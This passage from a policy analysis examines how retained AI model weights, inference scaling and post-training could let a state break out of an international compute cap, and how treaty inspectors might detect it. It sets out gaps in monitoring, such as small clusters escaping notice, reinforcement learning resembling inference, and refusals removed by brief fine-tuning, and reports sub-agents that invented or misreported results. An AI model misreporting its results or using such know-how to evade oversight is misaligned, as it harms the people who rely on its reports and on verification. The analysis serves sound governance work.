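Search combines the two. The model generates several possible next steps, a scoring method rates how promising each one is, and the program uses most of its compute on the best. Ord illustrates this with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Its network takes a position and outputs possible moves and an estimate of who will win. On its own, the final network had a rating of 3,055, roughly that of a professional. When a search program called the same network thousands of times per move to look ahead, the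 rating rose to 5,185. By the standard rating formula, the version without search would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with it. Search works well in Go because the rules are exact and a finished game has a clear winner. It is harder to estimate whether a half-finished research plan is promising.

Parallel agents can also cooperate by working on different parts of a task. This mainly saves time, and only if the task is easy to divide. The results also need checking. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which sub-agents invented or misreported results, although the main agent, which had been told to double-check, caught all five.

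McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with several shorter ones on the same total budget. Dividing the budget helped most on self-contained questions and least on tasks where the model works in a lasting environment, such as a set of files. This is probably because long tasks need a minimum number of tokens per attempt. AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives the example of The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so ten attempts of 3 million tokens would presumably all have failed.

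### What repeated attempts can achieve

If a model succeeds in a share p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

The term in brackets is the chance that one attempt fails, and raising it to the power k gives the chance that all k attempts fail. With a success rate of 5 per cent, 20 attempts give a 64 per cent chance of at least one success, and 60 attempts give 95 per cent. A party could thus turn a model that nearly always fails into a dependable one by using sixty times the compute, provided it can tell which attempt succeeded.

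Those 60 attempts yield about three right answers and 57 wrong ones, and without a checker, picking one at random is no better than making a single attempt. Taking the most common answer sometimes helps, as it did for R1-Zero in mathematics, but it fails if the model makes the same mistake more often than it gets the right answer. It also can't be used for programs or laboratory plans, where hardly any two answers are the same.

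An unreliable checker is not much better. Suppose it accepts every right answer and also a share f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

p / (p + f × (1 − p)).

If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of being right and the checker accepts one wrong answer in ten, only about a third of the accepted answers are right. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, even a checker that accepts one wrong answer in a hundred leaves ten wrong answers for every right one. More attempts produce more accepted answers but don't change these proportions, so harder tasks need checkers that accept a smaller share of wrong answers.

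McFadyen and colleagues measured how much a checker helps by letting models submit answers repeatedly within one attempt. In one condition the models learned whether each answer was right, and in the other only that the software had saved it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, resubmitting raised scores by 25.2 percentage points with feedback on correctness and 9.3 without it. Even the 9.3-point gain is an overestimate, because the researchers counted a question as solved if any submission was right. When they counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. On medical questions, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

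#### Astra's attempts at the Erdős problems

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but a model may fail every time for the same reason, such as never considering a necessary idea. The Erdős results show this.

In the official benchmark run, each model had one attempt at each of the 68 problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved two, and that GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Claude Fable solved none. Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and various scaffold changes. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems.

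| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

Of these 192 attempts, 14 (7.3 per cent) succeeded. If every attempt had had that chance of success, about three attempts per problem would have solved around a dozen of the 61 problems. But Astra solved only five, because its successes were concentrated on problems that suited it. Estimates based on an average success rate therefore overstate the benefit of repeated sampling. The figures are rough, since Epoch did not vary the budgets or the number of attempts systematically.

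The failures don't prove that the other problems were out of reach. A model with an even chance of solving a problem will fail three times in a row about one time in eight. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. This progress may be due more to a better model than to more attempts.

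The extra successes were expensive. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solution, while all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solution. Epoch also mistakenly metered Astra's budget at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, about half the real ones, so failed attempts actually used $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected the score by leaving out problem 1, which Astra had solved in that run for $405. They could not correct for Astra having paced its work using an incorrect figure for its remaining budget.

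### Cyber performance against the token budget

Repeated attempts and long runs work well for computer intrusion because the results are easy to check. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security firm Irregular, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget grew from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so they would have seemed impossible in a test with the smaller limit.

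The institute's later analysis estimates each model's time horizon, meaning the length of task it completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. One other recent model went from 40 minutes to 4 hours. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so progress over the past year looked about 60 per cent faster with the larger budget. If an agreement set its danger threshold using tests with a small budget, those tests would underestimate capability by more with each generation of retained models.

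Performance keeps improving up to surprisingly large inference budgets. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and finds no plateau on two simulated networks, one corporate and one industrial. However, McFadyen and colleagues tested five models on The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, with a limit of 100 million tokens, and found that two of them plateaued. The older of the two, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seems to have got stuck. The newer, a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, levelled off after completing most of the steps.

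None of this costs much per attempt. AISI paid about $10 for an average run with the 50-million-token limit, and never more than $60. In computing terms, 50 million tokens on a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 take at most

2 × 37 billion × 50 million ≈ 3.7 × 10^18 FLOP.

Sixteen H100 chips working at a tenth of their top speed could do this in about 40 minutes, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring under the MIRI draft could make dozens of such attempts a day.

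A party on a budget would look at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. When each attempt is allowed very few tokens, this cost is high because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the token limit grows, then rises again because the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that have already gone irrecoverably wrong. Once the cost starts rising, starting a new attempt is cheaper than continuing the old one.

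The simulations also make attacks look easier than they are. AISI says Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, but notes that its test networks are easier targets than real ones. Repeated attempts also help less on real networks, because a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

### Converting inference into training compute

These gains would be easier to compare with a training cap if one could express them in training compute. Ord cites a 2023 estimate by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI, who found that using ten times as much inference compute on a task can help as much as using 3 to 10 times as much pretraining compute. They also found that the gains often levelled off after inference had grown by a few factors of ten. Up to that point, the estimate amounts to

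equivalent increase in training compute = (increase in inference compute)^a, with a between about 0.5 and 1.

A hundredfold increase in inference would then be equivalent to training with 9 to 100 times the compute. A model trained at the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP would perform some tasks like a model trained with roughly 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. The techniques surveyed by Davidson and colleagues give a similar rate. The coding agent and verifier in the survey were equivalent to at least three to four times the training compute for each tenfold increase in inference.

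Those estimates come from models that could not reason at length, and the trade-off between inference and training compute has probably changed since. AISI's newer results allow a comparison with months of progress instead of training compute. At the smaller token budget, cyber horizons had been doubling every 4.7 months. Using twenty times as many tokens raised the horizon from 2 hours to 14, which is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress in the models themselves. This comparison holds only for cyber tasks with a clear test of success, and the progress over those months came from better algorithms as well as more training compute.

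Ord concludes that inference scaling makes training-compute thresholds less reliable but not useless. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times as much inference. Someone interested in only a few important tasks could use that much extra inference, or even 100,000 times as much. But models trained with more compute can use extra inference too, so the most capable systems will probably still be above the threshold. He suggests testing models with large inference budgets, or setting a lower training threshold for models post-trained for long reasoning. Applying the second suggestion in an agreement would require knowing a good deal about the post-training of each retained model.

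A party that uses a hundred times as much computation per task can do only a hundredth as many tasks on the same hardware. Ord infers that stolen weights become less valuable to someone who wants to run a model at scale, because the thief still has to pay for the inference. They possibly become more valuable to someone who needs a few very good answers, as in a breakout aimed at one dangerous design. Using a retained model as a large staff of AI researchers requires running it at scale, so the number of available chips would limit that use much more.

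A party could try to avoid using extra inference compute every time by training the model to give the better answers directly. AlphaGo Zero improved this way. It played games using search, trained its network to predict the search results, and then searched again with the stronger network. As of October 2025, Ord had seen no laboratory do this successfully with language models, and he thought it might plateau early. It would also be post-training, so the FLOP limit would apply again.

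### Where more computation helps less

McFadyen and colleagues raised the token budget from 16,000 to 10 million on HealthBench, a set of difficult medical conversations, and the score rose by 0.3 points. On a software benchmark, nearly doubling an already large budget also added 0.3 points. In research-level mathematics, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added nearly 12 points. AISI suggests that agents gain most where they can check their own work and recover from mistakes, and little where feedback is weak or absent. The software result shows that extra tokens can stop helping once the budget is large, even on a task with good tests.

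Research is the most important case for a breakout, because a party might want its retained model to help invent a better one. Kirgis and colleagues tested an AI agent's ability to do research, using the questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, received one question at a time, with six days, $3,000 of model use, and separate credits for experiments. The human authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

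The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, and ran hundreds of experiments without human help, except with one bug in the scaffold. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The researchers still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents had started with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' early ones, but gave up on them after small, inconclusive experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of trying a new approach. They also lost track of their instructions as the days passed. Both papers exceeded the page limit, and one agent never used the best review tool it had, although it had been told to.

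More compute would probably not have fixed these papers. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, and an extra day did not change the outcome. More reasoning per step did help, since trial runs without it produced much worse papers. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold. That agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. It found better data than the first agent but made most of the same mistakes.

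The sub-agent that reviewed the drafts never accepted one, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an outside tool, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. If a reviewer like the sub-agent can tell good research from bad, a party could use it to check repeated attempts or to provide the reward for reinforcement learning. But the sub-agent reviewed only bad papers in these experiments, so it may reject everything.

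Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some of the project's leaders disclose that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, whose abilities in AI research the company had deliberately limited, and GPT-6 Astra came out after the experiments. The rejections are good evidence about mid-2026 agents with general-purpose scaffolds, but a weak basis for predicting what later models could do.

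A breakout may not require open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues list experiments in which agents beat human experts at AI tasks with a fixed measure of success, such as training a small language model faster. A party that can break its programme into such tasks can check the results of each one, so it can use every method in this section. Nobody outside the leading companies knows how much of their progress comes from these measurable improvements and how much depends on choosing the right question.

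## What the cap counts and what inspectors can see

A retained model can become more dangerous through weeks of reinforcement learning, an afternoon of fine-tuning, a better scaffold or a larger inference budget. Whether a cap restrains any of these depends on how the agreement defines training and what inspectors can observe in a data centre. The MIRI draft is the best text to test because it sets a strict cap on post-training.

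### Where the draft draws the line

Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computation that optimises a model's weights, whether by the usual method of small corrections or by another kind of search or learning. Their list includes pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play, in which a model practises against itself.

The definitions count any training of a model created before the agreement as post-training, so a company that resumed ordinary pretraining on a 2025 model would face the limit of 10^23 FLOP, not the 10^24 allowed for a new model. The boundary between pretraining and post-training is less clear for new models. Reinforcement learning on them counts as pretraining if it comes before any adaptation to a particular task, so inspectors would have to decide where pretraining ends.

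Chips can work with 32-, 16- or 8-bit numbers, and they work faster with shorter ones. The draft also requires developers to report the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one.

Another definition lists the methods used to create frontier models, including data generation and training algorithms. It excludes anything that leaves a trained model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting. Scaffolds and longer reasoning also leave the parameters unchanged, so they add nothing to the FLOP count, however much they improve the model.

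Mistakes in counting could have serious consequences, because the parties must assume that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation was aiming to create superintelligence. Another article permits sanctions and, as a last resort, military action against anyone who tries to create it.

### What else the draft relies on

Scher and colleagues know that a FLOP limit misses a lot, and three other provisions are meant to help.

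Under Article IV, training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors check the code against it. The list also helps expose forbidden research, because an unfamiliar method in the code would suggest that it had taken place. But the techniques that turned V3 into R1 are already public. The list would slow a breakout considerably if it excluded reinforcement learning on general-purpose models, but hardly at all if it included every technique in use when the agreement began. The draft leaves this choice to the technical body.

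Article VIII restricts research into better ways of training general-purpose systems, training spread across many sites, and training methods designed to get around the thresholds. The technical body sorts this research into a controlled kind, which governments monitor, and a banned kind, which nobody may conduct, fund, teach or publish. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, remains unrestricted as long as it doesn't advance general abilities. In the commentary, Scher and colleagues say a ban would also need to cover advances in inference algorithms, but the only software methods the article mentions are training methods.

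Article XIII lets the technical body test models produced by declared training. The results help it decide whether to change the thresholds or the definition of restricted research. Under Article IV, it can pause a training run if the model looks worrying, but Article XIII gives it no comparable power to withdraw a finished model that does alarmingly well in a test.

The approved list and the tests apply only to runs large enough that developers must report them. The biology fine-tuning by O'Brien and colleagues was about a thousandth of the reporting threshold. Someone who did the same using a retained model and published methods would not have to follow the approved list or submit the result for testing. The research ban would not apply either, because it covers only work on new methods.

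### How other texts treat a modified model

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposes a much blunter rule, under which states would ban the development, transfer, possession and use of any system above 10^24 FLOP. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 would both be illegal to keep, so, at least on paper, it would not matter how much post-training or scaffolding could improve them.

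The Miotti treaty has no separate limit on post-training. Its threshold refers to the compute "required to develop" a system, which presumably includes later training. The phrase could also mean the least compute anyone would now need to build an equivalent system, an amount that falls as methods improve. The treaty states that dangerous systems will need less compute over time, partly because of new prompting techniques, and it requires the parties to review the threshold every year. It defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation but doesn't specify how to count the lower-precision arithmetic that developers now mostly use.

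The website If Anyone Builds It has another version of MIRI's Article IV with the same FLOP limits but weaker controls. This version has no list of approved techniques, and a developer may start a reported run if the international agency hasn't replied within 30 days, though the agency can extend that period. In the version by Scher and colleagues, a run can't start until American and Chinese inspectors have both approved it in writing.

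Two rules already in force deal with modified models, though neither forbids any training. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines address when a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one, with a provider's legal duties. The main test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 33 times the MIRI draft's limit on post-training. Even by the highest estimate, the training that turned V3 into R1 used well under a third of the compute used to train V3.

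California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The total includes compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A model pretrained with 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP would come under the law after another 3 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning.

| Text | What it counts | Effect on an existing model |
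|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Each training run | No post-training run above 10^23 FLOP |
| Miotti's treaty | Compute required to develop the system | No possession or use above 10^24 FLOP |
| EU guidelines | Compute used for the modification | Provider's duties above a third of the original compute |
| SB 53 | The original run plus later training | Developer's duties above 10^26 FLOP in total |

The European and Californian thresholds are far too high to restrain this kind of breakout. But California's SB 53 has a rule for adding up compute across successive training runs, and the MIRI draft lacks such a rule and needs one.

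### Four cases that test the definitions

#### Several runs in a row

Developers rarely train a model in one go. DeepSeek made R1 from V3 in four stages, alternating between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Articles II and IV of the MIRI draft don't specify whether these stages count as one run or four, and they have no rule for adding runs together. A company that updated its model every month with 3 × 10^22 FLOP of training would use 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP over a year, well above the limit for a single run.

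Inspectors would notice such a series, because every update of that size needs approval and either government's inspectors may refuse it. But the developer could fairly object that the agreement doesn't limit the updates' total compute. The simplest remedy would be to keep a running total for each model, starting on the day the agreement takes effect. The technical body may change definitions without a formal amendment, so it could add this rule unless the United States or China vetoed it. The total would still leave out runs below 10^22 FLOP, which nobody has to report.

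It also matters what such a total tracks. DeepSeek used R1-Zero only as a source of examples for R1, so a total that counted only the training done on R1's weights would leave out more than two thirds of the project's chip-hours.

#### Reinforcement learning that mostly generates attempts

The draft limits "training computation" without defining it. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from attempts that it first has to generate through ordinary inference. The natural reading is that this inference counts too, because a training run is any process that optimises the weights, and generating the attempts is part of that process.

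Whether writing attempts counts toward the cap matters more for some methods than for others. By the rough count used earlier for R1-Zero, writing the attempts took two of every ten operations. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their model on only a tenth of the answers it wrote. At two operations per weight to write a token and six to train on it, writing took about 77 per cent of the computation. If writing didn't count, their method could use more than four times as much computation as the cap allows.

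It is harder to decide what counts as training when the developer generates text separately. DeepSeek had an intermediate model write some 600,000 solutions and later used them for fine-tuning. The computation used to write them would count toward the cap if it took place within a reinforcement learning run, but probably not if it ran as a separate job on the same chips. A recital (an explanatory passage) in the EU AI Act includes synthetic data generation in a model's training compute. An international agreement could do the same, but inspectors would then need to know what an operator intended to do with the text its chips produced.

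#### A new scaffold on old weights

Suppose a laboratory writes software that lets a 2025 model manage long research projects, and the model's performance jumps as much as Astra's did on ARC-AGI-3. The laboratory hasn't trained anything, so the FLOP limit and the list of approved techniques don't apply. The tests in Article XIII don't cover the model either, because it predates the agreement and nobody has trained it further.

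The research ban might still cover the scaffold. Under the wording of Article VIII, a scaffold isn't a training method, and one built for a single application may be explicitly exempt. Judging by the commentary, though, a general-purpose scaffold looks like the sort of progress that Scher and colleagues want to stop. They also expect the technical body to track better ways of eliciting abilities. That body could respond to the laboratory's discovery by lowering the thresholds or redefining restricted research, but the old weights and the new software would still exist.

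#### A small model taught by a large one

The FLOP limit counts very little of the compute used in distillation. Suppose V3 writes a trillion tokens of explanations and solutions, and a developer uses them to train a new model with 8 billion weights. Generating the text takes 2 × 37 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP, and the training takes 6 × 8 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^22. Only the second figure clearly counts, and it is less than a twentieth of the 10^24 allowed for a new model. The 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train V3 doesn't count.

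The rest of the draft handles this case better than the other three. A run of this size needs approval, so inspectors would see all the training data and could ask which model wrote it. The draft's list of methods includes data generation, so the technical body could leave distillation off the approved list or allow it only from weaker models. It could also test the finished model. None of these controls apply below 10^22 FLOP, which is still enough compute to fine-tune a model the size of V3 on hundreds of thousands of another model's answers.

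### What inspectors can tell apart

Article V of the draft requires clusters above the size limit to be in declared facilities, and Article VII subjects their use to continuous monitoring. The monitoring may include resident inspectors, sealed cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, devices attached to the chips, and checks on what operators declare. If the technical body can't get enough assurance, the operator must switch off the chips.

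Inspectors and cameras can establish how many chips a facility has, how they are connected, and whether any leave. They can't tell what a chip is calculating. Power consumption gives some clues, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that inspectors could use it to classify the work reliably if a state wanted to deceive them. They think this might become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because they could then learn what each kind of work looks like.

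#### Network bandwidth

Training needs far more network bandwidth than inference. When many chips train one model together, they have to combine their corrections to the weights at every step. For a model the size of V3, one full set of corrections at 16 bits per weight is about 1.3 terabytes, while an answer of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes. Over a link of one gigabit per second, sending the corrections would take three hours and sending the answer less than a thousandth of a second. Exchanging corrections over that link at each of R1-Zero's 10,400 steps would take three and a half years.

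Scher and Thiergart therefore consider bandwidth limits especially promising. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but only a slow link to everything else. Such a group can serve users but can't usefully join other groups in a large training run. Inspectors could enforce the limit with minor changes to existing equipment and without seeing code.

This works much better against a pretraining run that needs thousands of chips than against post-training. At the speed the MIRI draft assumes, 128 H100s could do 10^23 FLOP in about nine days, if the model fits in their memory. Smaller groups would take longer, but large models need several chips with fast connections even for inference. V3's weights take up about 670 gigabytes at 8 bits each, more than eight H100s can hold. Scher and Thiergart designed their scheme with pretraining in mind, and note that agreements may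 later need to focus on post-training or inference.

#### Declared workloads

Inspectors can also audit computing time. The operator keeps a register of what every chip has done, inspectors confirm as many entries as they can, and the operator must show that the unconfirmed hours would not be enough for a prohibited run. At the chip speed in the MIRI draft, 10^23 FLOP takes about 28,000 chip-hours. The table gives the share of a facility's monthly chip-hours that a run of each size would need.

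| H100s in the facility | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.39% | 3.9% | 39% |
| 10,000 | 0.039% | 0.39% | 3.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.0039% | 0.039% | 0.39% |

A forbidden pretraining run would leave a noticeable share of chip time unaccounted for at a facility with 10,000 chips. Inspectors would have to account for more than 99.6 per cent of the facility's chip time to rule out a forbidden post-training run. Real reinforcement learning is less efficient than these figures assume, so it would be somewhat easier to notice. The whole R1 project, for example, took 147,000 chip-hours, which would be 2 per cent of the facility's chip time for the month.

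If the technical body applied its switch-off rule strictly at this level of precision, it might have to close most large facilities, including those that only serve customers. A more tolerant rule would keep them open, but the body could then miss the runs that the post-training limit is meant to prevent.

#### Re-running samples

To check the register, inspectors can pick entries at random and run the same work again on other chips. If a share f of the declared chip-hours is false, and a re-run always exposes a false entry, the chance that n re-runs find at least one is

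1 − (1 − f)^n.

With f at 0.39 per cent, about 770 re-runs of one chip-hour each would give a 95 per cent chance. That is a tiny fraction of the 7.2 million chip-hours that a facility with 10,000 chips has in a month, so the amount of computing is no obstacle. Finding a place to do the re-runs is difficult because they need the operator's code and weights. Scher and Thiergart think this would require a data centre that both sides trust not to leak either, which they call "a tall order".

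The register also has to be complete. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) approaches this by monitoring the link between a whole data centre and the outside world instead of monitoring individual chips. The paper explicitly leaves aside whether the declared work complies with an agreement, which is the harder question for post-training.

#### Inspections and devices on the chips

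The draft allows up to twenty challenge inspections a year of undeclared sites in each country. The host government must grant access within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision. That decision requires consensus, and the Council's first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory, though the other could still use its intelligence services to monitor it. In declared facilities that are sensitive for national security, foreign inspectors may get less physical access and have to rely more on automated checks, so a state planning a breakout would probably prefer to use one of these facilities.

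Better devices could reduce the need for access. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor next to each AI chip that takes snapshots of the chip's memory and compares them with the declared work. The processor sits inside a casing that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. But they warn that the vast majority of the verification methods they survey need years of research before anyone can use them.

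### Reinforcement learning looks like use

Most of the methods above are meant to distinguish training from inference, but reinforcement learning involves both. While the model writes its attempts, the chips run inference, as they would for paying customers. Writing attempts accounted for a minority of the operations in R1-Zero's training, but this step usually takes up most of the chips' time, so an inspector who looked at a random moment would most likely see inference.

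Re-running a sample from this phase would confirm that a particular model wrote a particular answer, but not whether the answer went to a user, a checker or a training set. Traffic between facilities might reveal more, since chips in ordinary use load the weights once, while chips in a reinforcement learning run need new weights after each update. But if the updates happen on the same group of chips, the outside link shows no sign of them.

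Unlike ordinary use, reinforcement learning changes a model's weights. An agreement could have each operator register a digital fingerprint of every retained model, a short code that changes if even one weight does. Memory snapshots could then show whether a facility is still running the registered version. Scher and Thiergart suggest a similar check for capability tests, using a protected area of the chip to show that the model being tested is the one in use.

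Developers may fine-tune a model without permission if they use less than 10^22 FLOP, so a changed fingerprint would not prove a violation. Inspectors would still have to find out how much computation produced the change. An agreement could make this easier by requiring operators to register every new version of the strongest retained models, however little training went into it. This would be a nuisance for companies that update their models often, but inspectors could then check a model's fingerprint against the registered versions.

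### Dangerous use of unchanged weights

If a model's weights haven't changed, the only thing left to check is how it is being used. Scher and colleagues admit that it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that nobody is using an existing one for something dangerous, such as research towards superintelligence. They accept this gap because the models of August 2025 did not seem capable enough for it to matter much. But they expect monitoring to become harder and more expensive, and perhaps impossible, if capabilities keep advancing before an agreement starts.

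AI companies already monitor some inference, for instance to detect customers who want help with biological weapons. Scher and colleagues are unsure how complete this monitoring is, or whether it would remain reliable with more capable models. A company also has an easier task than a foreign inspector, because it can read its customers' conversations and normally wants to catch the offender. Under an agreement, the operator might be the offender, and the text on its chips might include medical records or military secrets.

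Scher and Thiergart point out that monitoring a model's use requires knowing about every copy. Their most promising suggestion is to secure the weights so well that they can't leave one data centre, and to watch that data centre closely. They also suggest designing models to refuse to help violate international agreements, which they think is probably feasible for 2024 systems after a few years of research. Wallace and colleagues removed almost all of gpt-oss's refusals with a short training run, so the refusals would hold up only where the holder can't alter the weights. Neither suggestion helps with open-weight models, because inspectors can't find every copy and anyone who has one can retrain it.

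## How long a breakout from retained weights would take

Inspectors can miss a breakout for a while and still stop it if it takes long enough. Nobody has attempted one under a training cap, so there are no measured breakout times. But one can list the steps, estimate roughly how long each would take, and see which take the longest.

### A simple model

Before it trains anything, a party needs staff, chips, practice tasks, checkers and working software. It then trains the model, tests it and repairs whatever went wrong, probably more than once. If these steps follow one another,

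breakout time = preparation + rounds × (training time + testing and repair).

More chips shorten the training only up to a point, because some steps can't start until others have finished. So

training time = the longer of (FLOP ÷ cluster speed) and (number of updates × time per update).

Once others notice a breakout, governments have to use the remaining warning time to agree that the evidence is real, choose a response and carry it out.

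### Converting FLOP into days

Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, which works out at about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would therefore perform 9.9 × 10^19 per second, and a run at the draft's post-training limit would take

10^23 ÷ (9.9 × 10^19) ≈ 1,010 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

The table applies the same speed to other clusters and other runs.

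| H100s | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 73 days | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 100,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 12 days |

Scher and colleagues call their assumptions "realistic but optimistic". DeepSeek's chips seem to have run at about a third of the assumed speed when it pretrained V3, so a pretraining run on 100,000 chips might take 34 days instead of 12. The table's estimates for reinforcement learning are much less accurate.

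### Why reinforcement learning takes longer

R1-Zero's 10,400 updates took 197 hours on 512 chips, or about 68 seconds each. With 100,000 chips, DeepSeek could have used more hardware for each answer, but the model would still have had to generate the answer one token at a time. The updates also have to run in order, because each depends on the weights from the one before.

Long agent tasks make this much worse. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens per second and needs 500,000 tokens for one attempt. The attempt takes 83 minutes, even if its tools respond instantly. By the earlier estimate for a model that uses 200 billion weights per token, 10^23 FLOP is enough for about 100,000 such attempts. In batches of 512, as in R1-Zero's training, that makes 195 updates, so the run takes

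195 × 83 minutes ≈ 11 days.

About a hundred H100s running at the draft's speed could do all the arithmetic in that time, as could about 500 running at a fifth of that speed. Any additional chips would be mostly idle.

A developer can avoid some of the waiting by using larger batches and fewer updates, or by letting the model start new attempts before the last update is finished. The model may then learn less from each attempt, or learn from attempts by an out-of-date version of itself. Training could therefore take less than eleven days, but no party could do useful reinforcement learning on long tasks in 17 minutes.

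This makes detection harder, because a run that can't use more than 500 chips doesn't need a large data centre. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably are too, but they aren't sure about clusters of 1,000.

### Low, middle and high cases

The next table compares a breakout from retained weights with one that starts by pretraining a new model. Durations are in days. The run times come from the calculations in this section, and the other durations are illustrative assumptions.

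| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation for post-training | 14 | 90 | 270 |
| One reinforcement learning run | 8 | 11 | 32 |
| Testing and repair after each run | 7 | 14 | 28 |
| Number of rounds | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Total from a retained model | 29 | 165 | 570 |
| Extra preparation for pretraining | 30 | 120 | 365 |
| Pretraining, 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s | 12 | 34 | 68 |
| Total with fresh pretraining | 71 | 319 | 1,003 |

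In the low case, a leading AI company already has the people, tasks and software it needs. The tasks are short and easy to check, the training run takes as long as R1-Zero's, and the first attempt works.

In the middle case, a competent state laboratory uses published methods but has to build its own tasks and checkers. It trains on the long agent tasks described above and needs three rounds. In the high case, each attempt takes four hours because the model has to wait for slow software or simulations, and four of the five rounds fail.

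For fresh pretraining, the low case uses the draft's chip speed and the middle case uses the speed DeepSeek seems to have achieved with V3. In the high case, the party has to repeat the whole run. The extra preparation is for collecting and cleaning trillions of tokens of text and for small trial runs. There is little public evidence to check these rows against. According to *Research and Development*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how long they trained several of their largest systems.

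The comparison probably understates the value of retained weights, because it gives both models the same post-training. A finished commercial model has already had a great deal of reinforcement learning, which a new model would still need. On the other hand, a party might not need a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion weights, does about as well as Grok 4 on several benchmarks, though Grok 4 is nearly 90 times larger.

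#### How the head start depends on chips

On 100,000 chips, using retained weights saves about five months in the middle case, nearly four of which would have gone to preparation. The pretraining run takes only a few weeks. As the number of chips falls, the run soon takes longer than everything else.

| H100s | Fresh pretraining, low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 months | 10 months | 2.7 years |
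| 10,000 | 6 months | 1.7 years | 4.4 years |
| 1,000 | 3.4 years | 10 years | 21 years |

A party with 1,000 chips and retained weights would still need only about five months in the middle case, because its reinforcement learning can't use many more chips than that. The weights save this party almost ten years. They are therefore most useful to a party with a small hidden cluster, and much less useful to a government willing to expel the inspectors and use its largest data centres.

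The draft's limit of sixteen unmonitored chips would hinder a breakout. At a fifth of the speed the draft assumes, sixteen chips would take a year to complete a single run of 10^23 FLOP, and they wouldn't have enough memory to hold a large model.

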